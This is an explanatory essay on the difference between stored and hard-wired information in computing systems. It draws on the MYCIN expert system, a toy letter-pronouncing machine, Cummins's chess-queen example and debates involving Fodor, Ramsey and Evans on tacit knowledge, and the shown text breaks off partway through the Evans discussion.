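# Stored and hard-wired information in explanations of how a system computes its outputs

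## Two ways for a program to have the same information

A computing system can have a piece of information in two ways. *Stored* information is held in a state of the system, such as an entry in a list, and affects the output only after a separate process finds and reads that state. *Hard-wired* information is built into the structure of the system's processes, so the system acts in accordance with it without reading it from a store. For example, suppose two cash registers both add 20 percent sales tax. One keeps the number 20 in a memory cell, and a general multiplying routine fetches it at every sale. The other has gears that turn the tax wheel one notch for every five notches of the price wheel. Both registers print the same amounts on their receipts, so a shopper can't tell them apart, but a mechanic can by opening them.

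Explanations in psychology, philosophy and computer science often mention information. For example, one might say that a cash register charged £12 for a £10 item because it had the information that the tax rate is 20 percent. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether this explanation means the same thing for a register that stores the rate as for one that has it hard-wired, and about how to distinguish the two. The disagreement is older than today's language models, but it applies to them too, since a network can produce a fact that nobody typed into a list of facts.

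### Programs, data and the processes that read them

An algorithm, in the strict sense, is a procedure guaranteed either to find the correct answer in a finite time or to show that there is none. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a book by the builders of the medical program MYCIN, gives the example of opening a safe with three dials by trying every combination in turn. Listening for the tumblers to drop is much faster but isn't guaranteed to work, and the chapter calls such methods heuristics. Programmers also use "algorithm" more loosely, for any definite step-by-step procedure.

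A program is a procedure written in a form that a machine can carry out. Data are what the procedure works on, such as the prices at a till or the age of a patient. An interpreter is a process that reads a program as data and carries out its instructions. Because of interpreters, "program" can't be equated with "hard-wired", or "data" with "stored". A program that waits in memory for an interpreter is stored information, even though it is a set of instructions, because it does nothing until the interpreter finds and reads it.

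Some programs go further and keep nearly all their information about their subject in a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules as data. A general procedure called the inference engine finds entries in the knowledge base and draws conclusions from them. The word "inference" is used loosely in this field. *What is a Knowledge Representation?* (Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits, 1993) uses it for "any way to get new expressions from old", whether or not the step is logically sound.

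### MYCIN

A group at Stanford University began building MYCIN in the early 1970s to advise physicians on which antibiotics to use for bacterial infections. Its medical knowledge took the form of if-then rules. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (van Melle) gives one of them, RULE036, in both the program's internal code and English. Under this rule, if an organism's Gram stain (a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups) is negative, and the organism is rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*. The rule gives this conclusion a certainty of 0.6, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

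The engine works backward from goals, which is usually called backward chaining. If the goal is to identify an organism, the engine retrieves a list of the rules whose conclusions bear on identity, including RULE036, and checks each rule's conditions against the patient's data. If a condition depends on something not yet known, finding it out becomes a subgoal, and the engine turns to the rules that draw conclusions about it. If those rules don't supply the answer, the program asks the physician, and if the physician can't answer, the engine ignores the rule and goes on. Forward chaining runs in the other direction. Given A, "if A then B" and "if B then C", an engine first adds B and then C.

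This cycle contains nothing specific to bacteria. It works the same way whatever the rules are about, so a new rule needs no new procedure. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe explains that the group deliberately did not link the rules into a fixed decision tree. Each medical attribute, such as the identity of an organism, had a list of the rules that could set its value, and the engine used that list to find which rules to try. The collection grew from 200 rules in 1975 to almost 500 by 1978, and van Melle reports that experts and programmers could add, delete or change individual rules without drastically affecting overall performance.

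MYCIN's builders wrote it in LISP, a programming language that draws no line between programs and data. The body of each rule was code that the machine could run directly. Other routines treated the same rule as text, either translating it into English or checking whether one of its conditions was already known to be false, so that the engine could discard the rule without working through it. A MYCIN rule was therefore both program and data. It counts as stored information because it had no effect on the advice until some other process retrieved it.

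MYCIN's builders wanted to know whether they had kept medical knowledge out of the inference engine. In the fall of 1974 van Melle set out to replace the medical rules with fifteen rules about a car's horn circuit, which he wrote from a 1975 Pontiac service manual. According to *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, the project supported the group's belief that a new knowledge base could replace the old one. The test was limited, since diagnosing a horn didn't require weighing uncertain evidence and so left much of the engine unused. The general version of the engine that followed was more useful to the group, which rebuilt MYCIN on it. The horn project also showed that the engine's own code took shortcuts in several places. For example, it used the term "organism" to mean "cause", which fits an infection but not a broken horn. The programmers had hard-wired this medical assumption into the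 engine, apparently without noticing, rather than stating it in a rule.

*Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) lists the separation among the principles on which builders of such systems widely agreed. One advantage was that it made explanations easy to produce. At any question during a consultation, the physician could type WHY or HOW, and the program would print rules in answer.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which a program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital and the physician types WHY. The program answers that it is trying to determine the category of the organism. It lists three conditions already established (Gram-negative, rod-shaped, able to grow with or without oxygen) and one still open, that the patient did *not* catch the infection in hospital. If that condition also holds, there is strongly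 suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. The answer ends with the name of the rule, RULE037. A second WHY moves one step up the chain of reasoning, and the program answers that it needs the category to determine the organism's identity, by RULE003. HOW moves down the chain. When the physician asks how the program established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, it cites RULE027. For the Gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

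The program draws these answers from a record it keeps as it runs, so they are more than plausible stories about the output. For each goal, the record lists the rules the engine tried, whether each one succeeded, and why any failed. The program can therefore also explain why it did not reach a conclusion. In a dialogue that van Melle prints, a user asks why streptococcus is not a possibility. The program answers that RULE033 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, but the rule requires a spherical organism and this one was already known not to be spherical, so the engine never tried the rule. When MYCIN's printout cites a rule, there is an identifiable entry for that rule and a specific occasion when the engine retrieved it.

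The printed rules mostly leave out the medical reasons behind them, a gap that *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* addresses. A physician who wanted to know why the program works backward from goals would also get no rule in reply, because no rule tells it to. Scott and colleagues note that the explanation routines could read the rules but did not read the engine's code. The programmers had built the necessary information about the engine into the routines themselves. MYCIN thus had both stored and hard-wired information, but its explanations covered almost only the stored kind. A later textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, keeps the same distinction. Under the heading *Knowledge-Level Explanation*, a "how" question brings up only statements that someone gave the system, and the user need not know anything about the procedure that combined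 them.

### A machine that pronounces three-letter strings

MYCIN is too big to analyse by hand, so a toy machine makes the comparison easier. The example draws on the philosopher Martin Davies, who used letter-sound rules to analyse what it is to know a rule tacitly. The machine takes a string of three letters and produces its sound. The first letter is one of five consonants (B, D, F, M, S), the second is one of the five vowels, and the third is one of five other consonants (G, L, N, P, T). There are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible strings, including words such as BAT and MOP and non-words such as FEP. Each letter always has the same sound, so 15 letter-sound rules are enough to determine all 125 pronunciations.

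Here are four ways to build it.

The *rule-table machine* has a table with 15 entries, one of which pairs the letter B with the sound /b/. Given BAT, a search process compares B with each letter in the table until it finds a match, then sends the paired sound to the loudspeaker. It then does the same for A and T. MYCIN works the same way on a larger scale. The search process itself contains no information about B, and with a different table it would pronounce a different alphabet.

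The *converter machine* has 15 small circuits and no table. Each circuit connects one input letter to one output sound. When B comes in, the B circuit fires and the loudspeaker produces /b/, without any part of the machine looking anything up.

The *string-table machine* also has a table, but each of its 125 entries pairs a whole string with its pronunciation, so there is no entry for B. The search process looks for BAT and reads off the sound of "bat".

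The *string-response machine* has 125 separate circuits, one for each string on its list. For example, one circuit fires when the input is BAT and plays a recording of "bat".

| | One item for each letter | One item for each string |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored** (a process searches a table) | Build 1: rule table, 15 entries | Build 3: string table, 125 entries |
| **Hard-wired** (no search) | Build 2: 15 converters | Build 4: 125 responses |

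All four machines produce the same sound for every input, so no one can identify which machine is in the box from its inputs and outputs alone. The table's two dimensions are whether a process reads the information from a store and whether the machine handles the strings by general rules or case by case. Everyday vocabulary blurs the two distinctions. The rule-table machine looks up its rules in a table, even though "lookup table" sounds like the opposite of a rule. "Hard-wired" can mislead too, because it suggests one fixed response to one stimulus, while the B converter works in 25 different strings, including any that the machine has never processed before.

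Whether a machine is general and whether its information is stored are separate questions, as changing the machines shows. Suppose the owner wants B to sound like /v/. She rewrites one entry in the rule-table machine or refits one circuit in the converter machine. The string table needs 25 new entries, one for each string that begins with B, and the string-response machine needs 25 new recordings. The number of changes depends on whether the machine is general, and whether she edits a table or rebuilds a circuit depends on whether the information is stored. Adding a sixth first consonant would likewise take one new item in each general machine and 25 in each of the others.

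### Three other distinctions

Many of the terms used to distinguish stored from hard-wired information are also used for other distinctions, and some arguments on the subject are persuasive because they switch between these meanings.

Whether information is stored or hard-wired is a separate question from whether the system is conscious of it. MYCIN's rules were plainly stored, but that doesn't settle whether the program was conscious of them. Being aware of hard-wired information doesn't make it stored, either. A neurologist can say exactly what her leg will do when a colleague taps her knee, but the reflex doesn't use that knowledge.

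Whether information is stored or hard-wired depends on how it affects the output now, not on whether it was learned or innate. A factory can ship the rule-table machine with its table already filled in, and a converter machine could form its connections gradually by training on recordings of a teacher. Hard-wired information need not be permanent either, since an owner who wants a different B can swap the converter.

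The distinction most likely to cause confusion is between what a system states and what only follows from it, because "implicit" can describe either the latter or hard-wired information. Both uses appear in the MYCIN book. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* gives two rules, "if A then B" and "if B then C", and calls "if A then C" an implicit rule. No one wrote this rule down, but it follows from the two that were written, and the engine can act on it by chaining them. Scott and colleagues use the word differently when they say that a programmer can use information about the engine "implicitly" in writing the explanation code. That information shows only in how the code behaves and doesn't follow from any entry. In the toy machine, the rule table implies the pronunciation of BAT without containing an entry for it, and the search process finds it by reading three entries. The converter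 machine states nothing, so nothing in it can be implicit in the first sense.

### What "used the information" claims

Suppose an engineer adds a HOW command like MYCIN's to the rule-table machine. After the machine pronounces BAT, the command prints the entries that the search found, starting with "B is pronounced /b/". She can also add a printer to the converter machine and have it print the same line whenever the B circuit fires. On the rule-table machine, the line records that a search reached a particular entry and read it. The identical line from the converter machine describes what a circuit does, because no entry was searched for or read there.

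The table entry has a meaning, but that doesn't distinguish it from the B converter. According to Davis and colleagues, a data structure becomes a representation through its correspondence to something in the world, together with the constraints that this correspondence imposes. Their claim is about data structures, and the B converter isn't one. But the converter links the letter B to the sound /b/ just as reliably as the table entry does, so if correspondence were all that mattered, it would be hard to say why the entry carries the information and the converter doesn't.

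Both machines pronounce B as /b/ in all 25 strings, and in each, one identifiable part is responsible. Only the rule-table machine has an entry that another process reads. If we explain the output by saying that the machine "used the information that B is pronounced /b/", are we making the same claim about the converter machine as about the rule-table machine?

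## The view that stored and hard-wired information explain in different ways

On one view, "it used the information that B is pronounced /b/" is literally true of the rule-table machine, because a process in it reads an entry. The converter machine, on this view, only does what the information describes, so an explanation of its output should describe how it works without citing the information. The philosopher Robert Cummins developed this view in detail, starting from a story about a chess program.

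### The chess program and its queen

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an early queen is an easy target, and the designer could usually count on chasing it around the board. But according to Dennett, none of the rival program's many levels of explicit representation contained anything that meant "I should get my queen out early". *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) summarises the position Dennett drew from such cases as the claim that beliefs and desires need not be internal states that help to cause behaviour.

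Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, accepts that people often describe systems this way and that doing so helps them. He objects that Dennett doesn't ask how such a description relates to what the system actually represents.

Cummins first argues that the program's text is the wrong place to look for the missing sentence, because a running system builds representations that appear nowhere in the text. Suppose that whenever circumstance C obtains, one instruction has the system construct the goal of deploying its currently highest-rated piece. The instruction doesn't mention the queen. But if C usually comes up early in the game, when the queen is the highest-rated piece, the system will usually construct the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN early. This goal would be a run-time representation, one that exists while the system works on an input, and the designer's remark would describe it literally.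 Cummins thinks the real program may well have been like this, but he finds the case boring, so he assumes that the system never constructs or uses any representation with that content.

The remark might then mean only that the program behaves as if it had the goal. Cummins pursues a more interesting reading, in which the information is in the system and helps explain its moves, even though no symbol there has that content. He calls such information *inexplicit*. It can be false, as in this example, since bringing the queen out early is usually bad chess.

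### Information without a symbol

Some inexplicit information lies in the flow of control, the order in which a program carries out its instructions. Cummins imagines a program that looks for faults in circuits and checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. When it reaches the instruction CHECK THE CAPACITORS, the system has the information that the power supply is working, because it could not have reached that instruction otherwise. Its memory need not record this fact. Programmers constantly rely on information of this kind.

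This kind of information depends on every route to the instruction. If a second programmer adds a shortcut that jumps straight to the capacitor tests, the program will still run them as though the power supply were fine. An engineer who then searches the memory for a false entry about the power supply won't find one, because the program never stored that information.

The queen's early moves could arise in the same way. Suppose the chess program considers its pieces from least to most valuable, and turns to a more valuable piece only if it finds no acceptable move with a lesser one. This order seems likely to keep the queen from moving early. But suppose the programmer also designed the scoring routine for the middle and end of the game, so that it favours aggressive moves. Few early moves with lesser pieces are aggressive enough to be accepted, so the program reaches the queen much sooner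 than the programmer intended. Reaching the queen amounts to assuming that no other move will do, but no symbol in the program expresses that assumption.

Other inexplicit information lies partly in the environment. Cummins gives the example of directions to his house that consist only of left and right turns and counts of intersections and houses. The directions determine where he lives without stating it, and his address doesn't follow logically from them and the starting point. Someone with directions to Cummins's house and to Paul's could tell whether the two men live in the same place only by following both sets on the ground or on a detailed map. Yet if the directions to Cummins's house led to the bus depot, the traveller could rightly complain that they were wrong.

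Opponents play the same role for the chess program as terrain does for directions. If the program's tactics aim at early control of the centre and aren't very good, strong opponents will respond in similar ways, and the program will then be able to protect its knights only by bringing out the queen. The programmer has no view about early queen moves, and none is written into the program. Cummins remarks that the goal of bringing the queen out early belongs to the opponent, though the flaw is still in the program, just as the location of his house is in the directions to it.

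### Executing a rule and representing it

A rule that a system carries out is the case closest to a hard-wired machine. Researchers in artificial intelligence once argued about whether to give programs their knowledge as procedures or as statements. By Cummins's account, they ended up using whichever was convenient for the task, and Drew McDermott told his colleagues in 1976 never to raise the subject again. Cummins returned to it because he thought that choosing by convenience had obscured a real difference.

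Cummins's example is a program that diagnoses faults in household appliances. A novice knows, as most people do, that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in. When the toaster doesn't start, the novice reasons from this belief to the subgoal of checking the plug. An expert skips the reasoning and follows a rule: if the appliance doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in. According to Cummins, the expert knows what to do while the novice has to work it out, so they differ in speed and in the mistakes they make. He rejects the once common view that they have the same knowledge in two formats. The novice's belief also has uses that the expert's rule lacks. For example, someone who wants to be sure that a toaster won't start while she repairs it can conclude from the belief that she should unplug it.

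A program can have the expert's rule as an entry in its memory or as an instruction that it executes. If the rule is in memory, Cummins is willing to say that the program knows it. Executing a rule means making the transitions it describes, which a system can do without any state that encodes the rule.

Suppose the chess program contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, then deploy the queen". The programmer believed that the queen should be deployed early. According to Cummins, the device that runs the program has a disposition to deploy it early, not a belief that it should. The device represents the rule only in the degenerate sense in which a rubber band represents "if pulled, then stretch". It does represent the positions of the pieces and the fact that the game is in its early stage, because other instructions create and store those representations.

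Cummins gives two necessary conditions for a representation to count as knowledge or belief, and doesn't claim that they are sufficient. The representation must be available as a premise in reasoning, and it must be open to evaluation in the light of evidence. The chess device can combine the represented fact "the knight is on f3" with other facts to work out a threat, and it can correct the entry when the knight moves. It can do neither with the queen instruction, which is a rule it executes.

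In reply to the objection that the instruction is stored in a file on the computer's disk, Cummins says that the file is data for a different system. On a general-purpose computer, an interpreter runs the file and so brings the chess-playing system into operation. The instruction is an entry in the interpreter's database, but the chess system has no access to it. If engineers build the same chess system directly in circuitry, no component represents the program, and the system merely embodies it.

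The same information can be stored for one system and hard-wired for another. In an interpreted chess program, the queen rule is stored information for the interpreter but hard-wired for the chess system, because no process that works out moves consults it. Anyone who says that some information is stored therefore has to specify the system whose processes read it.

Cummins's distinction between knowledge and mere execution also doesn't match the distinction between stored and hard-wired information. MYCIN's rules passed the first of his tests, because the inference engine retrieved and chained them together. They failed the second, because MYCIN had no procedure for re-evaluating a rule when its advice turned out badly. If both tests are necessary, the rules were stored but were not knowledge in his full sense.

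Cummins argues that explanation by executed rules is more basic than explanation by knowledge. A rule stored in memory does nothing until control passes to some process that applies it, and a well-known regress argument relies on the same point. The system also has representations only because it executes instructions. In the chess device, an instruction to update the current position after each of the opponent's moves creates the entries that count as its knowledge of the game. Explaining a move by what the device knows therefore depends on some account of what it executes, whereas an account of what it executes need not mention any knowledge. Cummins accuses the cognitive science of his day of a "fixation" on knowledge representation that led it to neglect everything a system isn't representing when it thinks.

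### Fodor's requirement

Jerry Fodor, the main promoter of the idea that thinking takes place in a language-like code, held that a certain kind of cause requires explicit representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* sets out the theory behind this requirement, which says that a person believes that P if and only if she stands in the right relation to a mental representation that means P, and that thinking is a causal sequence in which such representations occur. When someone reasons from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the match is off" to "the match is off", occurrences of the first two representations cause an occurrence of the third.

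In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor summarized the requirement as "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", a slogan that Chandler quotes. If an explanation cites the content of a thought as a cause, the system must contain a representation with that content. Fodor did not extend the requirement to the rules that lead from one thought to the next. In the example, the reasoner needs representations of the two premises but not of the rule "from P and 'if P then Q', infer Q", which can be built into the machinery.

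Given this requirement, the queen remark can be understood in two ways. If "get the queen out early" causes the move as a premise causes a conclusion, there must be a symbol for it somewhere. If there is no symbol, it can at most be a rule by which the program gets from a represented position to a move. Chandler reports that Fodor, like Cummins, understood Dennett's example in the second way, as a case of procedural knowledge. That label doesn't quite fit Cummins's own usage, because he reserves "procedural knowledge" for rules that are in memory.

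Fodor knew that people ascribe beliefs more freely than this. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the belief that lions don't eat with knives and forks, which most people would accept at once but few have ever considered. According to Chandler, Fodor didn't object to such ascriptions, but he denied that a belief nobody has yet formed can explain anyone's behavior. He drew a comparison with the word "water", which people once applied to all sorts of liquids. Chemists then found that H₂O was what quenched thirst, so pure samples became the core cases and the rest became derivative. In the same way, explicit representations make explanations by belief work, and ascriptions that don't pick one out are derivative.

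He also argued that planets don't know Kepler's laws, because they move in accordance with those laws but no state that represents the laws helps to cause their motion. This is a good argument against the view that acting in accordance with some information is enough for having it. But it doesn't settle the case of the converter machine, because an engineer built that machine to get the pronunciations right, and planets have no such purpose.

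Cummins and Fodor thus agree about what knowledge requires, but they disagree about what can explain a system's behavior when that requirement isn't met. Cummins thinks an observer can rightly describe the chess system as containing inexplicit information, and that this description is essential to explaining what the system does. Fodor thinks an ascription of belief has no such explanatory force unless it picks out an internal representation.

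### Ramsey and the job description

By the time William Ramsey wrote *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), researchers were calling almost every part of a neural network a "representation". Ramsey recalls asking in the 1980s how the nodes and connections of such networks functioned as representations. He got a shrug and was asked what else they could be doing. In the book, he argues that anyone who calls a physical state a representation must explain how the state serves as one in the system, in a way that makes its content relevant to how the system works. He calls this the job description challenge.

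One notion he tests is tacit representation. The chapter *Tacit representation and its problems* describes it as resting on a close link between a system's dispositions and information that the system supposedly represents "inexplicitly". On this notion, the whole functional architecture, meaning the system's fixed basic operations, is supposed to encode what the system knows how to do, and there is typically no separate structure for each item of information.

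Ramsey concludes that the notion fails the challenge because it confuses representations with dispositions. Grush (2008), in a review also titled *Representation Reconsidered*, identifies two arguments for this. The first is that dispositions are everywhere, so if having one amounted to representing something, nearly everything would be a representation. The second is that an explanation loses nothing if we replace talk of representation with talk of dispositions.

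The converter machine's B circuit is one structure for one item of information, so the worry about information spread through a whole architecture doesn't apply to it. But Ramsey argues elsewhere in the book that a part which responds reliably to one thing and causes another is only a relay, and the B circuit is clearly a relay. An engineer can fully explain how the machine operates by describing the path from the letter key through the circuit to the loudspeaker, and adding that the circuit "has the information" that B is pronounced /b/ wouldn't help her repair it.

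Ramsey is stricter than Cummins about the language of representation, although Cummins never said that a system represents the rules it executes. Cummins still describes the system in terms of propositions, such as "the queen should come out early", and insists only that nobody mistake this for a description of beliefs. Ramsey sees no reason to describe a disposition as a representation.

Both reviewers of the book found the argument too quick in places. Grush objects that Ramsey ties kinds of representation too closely to kinds of model, discussing tacit representation mainly in connection with neural networks although it also appears in classical programs. The circuit tester and the chess program support Grush's objection, since both are classical programs that contain information in their control structure. The objection does not challenge Ramsey's verdict on tacit representation, but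 it means that the verdict applies to parts of conventional software as much as to neural networks.

Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, raises a different problem. Ramsey accepts that content helps explain the success of a system that reasons with an internal model, because without content we could not explain why manipulating the model leads to the right result in the world. Sprevak replies that the same reasoning covers many states that Ramsey dismisses as relays. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges can stand in for edges in an animal's model of its surroundings, and that role helps explain why the animal's inferences succeed. His reply is persuasive for detectors, which stand in for something while other processes do the reasoning, but it is harder to extend to an executed rule. When the chess device brings its queen out, no internal state stands in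 for "queens should come out early" while some other process reasons about it, so if content helps explain that move, it must do so in some other way.

### What MYCIN could not explain

William Clancey encountered a practical version of the problem with GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. He expected MYCIN's existing WHY and HOW answers to provide much of the teaching, but in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* he reports his surprise at how little they could help a student.

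One thing missing from MYCIN's explanations was the reason for some of its rules. For example, it had a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program had no record of this, in the rule or elsewhere. In answer to WHY, it could cite the rule but couldn't justify it.

The omission wasn't always an oversight. Clancey found that physicians who believed and followed a rule often couldn't say why it was correct, or took so long to give a reason that they clearly hadn't gone through it when they applied the rule. They didn't need to, because the intermediate steps are the same for every patient. Those steps matter when a case is unusual. A physician who knows that the rule protects a child's teeth can decide to break it when the infection threatens the child's life, but MYCIN had no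 basis for making that exception.

The other gap concerned strategy, and here the information did affect what the program did. RULE543 has four conditions: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. If all four hold, there is some evidence for *E. coli* (0.4) and two other bacteria. The order of the conditions is logically irrelevant, but the engine took them up in the order they were written, so it always established meningitis before it asked whether the meningitis was bacterial. The program couldn't explain this order because the author's reason for it wasn't in any rule.

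Clancey listed the goals in the order the engine settled them and recovered a sensible plan. The program first determined whether there was an infection, then what kind it was, and only later which bacteria to treat. He concluded that the rules implicitly contained both a classification of diseases and a strategy for working through it from the general to the specific.

A rule about alcoholism closely resembles Cummins's circuit tester. One of its conditions is that the patient is over 17, and the next is that the patient is an alcoholic. The engine therefore reaches the alcoholism condition only after establishing that the patient is over 17. The assumption behind this order, that children aren't alcoholics, isn't stated anywhere in the program and shows only in which questions the program skips.

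Some regularities in the program's questions had no strategy behind them. The engine tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected only the order in which people had entered the rules. The program asked about alcohol before steroids because RULE535, the alcoholism rule, came before RULE543. An observer might wrongly conclude that the program had information about which risk is more important. This counts against ascribing information to a system purely because its behaviour fits the ascription, which Cummins criticises Dennett for doing.

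To remedy this, Clancey and a colleague wrote the strategy down. They reorganised the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, in which separate rules govern the order of work. One of these rules directs the program to pursue any unusual causes of a disease. For bacterial meningitis, the program uses the label "unusual causes" to retrieve a list of organisms to investigate. The strategy had been implicit in the order of the clauses, and now it was stored information. The conversion took many hours of consultation with the original authors, who had to help work out what their own rules were doing.

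The case supports Cummins's practical point, since information that MYCIN only executed did not appear in its explanations. But the knowledge base did contain the clause order, and a programmer could have written a routine to inspect it and report which condition comes first. That routine would still have needed another source for the *reason* behind the order. MYCIN therefore lacked the reason altogether, whereas it had the order but no process to read it. The difference between representing and executing accounts only for its failure to report the order.

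### Is the chess system real?

In *Can Computers Carry Content "Inexplicitly"?*, Skokowski (1994) challenges Cummins's central example, a chess-playing device that executes the queen rule without representing it. Skokowski argues that no such device can exist, because interpreting the program and implementing it both produce explicit representations of the content that Cummins calls inexplicit.

The objection has some force for a program on an ordinary computer. Each time the rule takes effect, the machine must fetch some coded form of it, and changing that code would change the move. Cummins says that the code is there for the interpreter, not for the chess system. But the two run on the same hardware at the same time, and a critic can fairly ask what makes them two systems, other than Cummins's decision to describe them separately.

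His two marks of belief provide an answer. The processes that evaluate positions and choose moves can read the entries for the pieces but not the program file. This difference is in the machine, and an engineer could test it by altering the program so that its move-choosing processes could read the file. Skokowski therefore seems to be right that a representation of the rule exists in the computer and helps to cause the move. But it doesn't follow that the rule is available to the chess system as a premise, which is what Cummins denies.

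His objection is also weaker against a device with no program. The converter machine has no interpreter and no file, and nothing fetches a code for "B is pronounced /b/" when the B circuit fires. A critic could find an explicit representation in the machine only by counting the circuit itself as one, and then "explicit" would no longer distinguish the converter from the table entry.

### Predictions in terms of content

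The designer's remark about the queen also supports a different objection. The remark let him predict the program's play, and it supported counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, the queen would probably still have come out early if he had opened with different moves. According to the objection, if an executed rule and a stored rule support predictions and counterfactuals in the same words, the information explains in the same way in both cases.

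It matters which counterfactuals an ascription supports. Supporting some counterfactuals can't be enough, since even a rubber band on a desk would have stretched if someone had pulled it. Suppose two chess programs make the same moves in ordinary games. One stores the claim "bringing the queen out early helps to win" and has a general procedure for choosing moves that serve its current goal. The other executes the rule "if it is early, deploy the queen". If their owner changes the goal to losing, so that her young son can win, the first program will stop bringing its queen out early, because the stored claim now counts against that move. The second will bring its queen out as before. "It thinks an early queen helps to win" therefore leads to a correct prediction about the first program and a false one about the second.

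The best defence of the view seems to be that an explanation that cites stored information implies that the information can combine with other goals and premises, whereas one that cites an executed rule doesn't. But storing information isn't enough to let it combine in this way. If the only process that reads the queen claim uses it to trigger a queen move, the program will behave like the one that executes the rule, even though the claim is an entry in a list.

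Openness to evidence, the second of Cummins's marks, separates the cases less clearly. A system that stores the queen claim might lower its confidence in it after a run of defeats. But a converter machine that learns from recordings also changes in response to evidence. If the teacher starts to pronounce B differently, further training will alter the B circuit to fit the new facts, even though no process weighs a statement about B. Cummins could answer that the training changes the machine without giving it anything to evaluate. That answer depends on *how* the evidence brings about the change, and his remarks about evidential assessment are too brief to decide the case.

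Some philosophers think that content can explain a system's behaviour even if no symbol in the system carries that content, because the content shows what the behaviour is for. Chandler develops this idea on Dennett's behalf. Certain fungi form a small loop that strangles a roundworm when the worm rubs against them. On Chandler's proposal, the fungus tacitly desires to kill and eat the worm because that outcome is the biological function of the response, even though the fungus's only relevant internal state registers the worm's touch. The proposal doesn't attribute tacit desires to planets, because their motion has no function.

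The proposal fits the converter machine well but the chess program badly. Chandler says that the program wants its queen out early because bringing it out early is a function of its design. But the designer in Dennett's story was pointing out a fault in a competitor's program, and in several of Cummins's versions the early queen is an accident. If function determines content, those versions contain no desire for an early queen, even if ascribing one predicts their play well.

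Chandler also describes a more cautious proposal by Fred Dretske. A hungry rat has learned to press a lever for food when a red light flashes. One internal state registers the light and another corresponds to the desire for food, but no state has the content "pressing the lever when the light is on brings food". Dretske allows the rat a tacit belief with this content, provided that the connection involved operates on states that themselves have content. The rubber band fails this condition, but a chess device that executes the queen rule can meet it, because the rule operates on a represented position. The condition also raises a problem for Ramsey's proposal to speak only of dispositions. The device is disposed to move the queen when its record of the game has a certain content, and no one can describe the disposition in those terms without mentioning that content. Ramsey could still insist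 that only the record has content, not the rule.

Cummins's contrast also leaves open which rules a machine executes when it has no program text. The converter machine and the string-response machine both lack a table, so he would say that both merely execute rules. But the outputs of each fit "if the letter is B, produce /b/" and a list of 125 rules for whole strings equally well. One can look up an interpreted program's instructions in the interpreter's file, but for these machines one can only look at the parts. The converter machine has one circuit for B, while the string-response machine has 25. In this respect the B converter resembles the B entry in the rule table more than it resembles the recordings, although the entry is stored and the converter is not.

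## The view that a shared internal cause is enough

Human speakers raise the same problem as a machine without program text, because no one can look up the rules they follow. The linguist Noam Chomsky claimed in the 1960s that every speaker of a language knows its grammar. This knowledge is *tacit*, in that few speakers can state the rules and most lack the technical concepts linguists use to do so. Chomsky also held that children are born knowing principles common to all human languages, but whether such knowledge is innate is a separate question from what having it consists of.

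The alternative to Chomsky's claim is that a grammar merely describes what speakers do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares them to a cyclist rounding a corner, whose movements fit a complicated set of equations that she needn't know to keep her balance. In favour of Chomsky's claim, someone who has heard only a small sample of English can understand almost any new English sentence, which is hard to explain unless she works out its meaning from information about the words and how they combine.

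The philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out in 1972 that different sets of rules can fit the same behaviour. Suppose that boys in one Danish school learn English from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, while boys in another learn it from the streamlined grammar of the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so both fit the speech of all the boys, but in Quine's words "each system guides the behavior of only half the boys". We can find out which grammar guides each boy by asking which book he studied. But a child who picks up English at home has no book, so if two grammars fit everything she says, it is unclear what could make one of them the grammar that guides her.

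Fodor argued in 1968 that if the best simulation of an organism's behaviour works by running through certain instructions, then the organism tacitly knows those instructions, because like effects have like causes. The pronouncing machines show why this isn't enough. An engineer who hears a sealed machine pronounce all 125 strings could simulate it with 15 letter rules and conclude that it has those rules. Her colleague could simulate it with 125 recordings and conclude that it has recordings. Fodor did require the simulation to be optimal, and 15 rules are more economical than 125 recordings, but the sealed machine may not have the more economical design.

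### Evans's hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in 1981 that the answer lies in how a speaker's abilities are connected. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which form a hundred sentences. For example, every sentence with the name "a" is about John, and every sentence with the predicate "F" means that someone is bald, so "Fa" means that John is bald.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a philosopher's blog post on the debate that followed, sets out three theories of this language. The first lists the hundred sentences with their meanings. The second has ten rules for the names, ten for the predicates, and one for combining a name with a predicate. The third has only twenty rules, because each predicate rule includes the instruction for combining the predicate with a name. All three assign the same meanings to the hundred sentences,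 so a speaker's understanding of those sentences fits each theory equally well.

Evans suggested that to say someone tacitly knows one of these theories is to say she has a separate disposition for each expression that has its own rule in the theory. On the list theory she has a hundred dispositions. On either of the others she has twenty, each of which helps her understand ten sentences.

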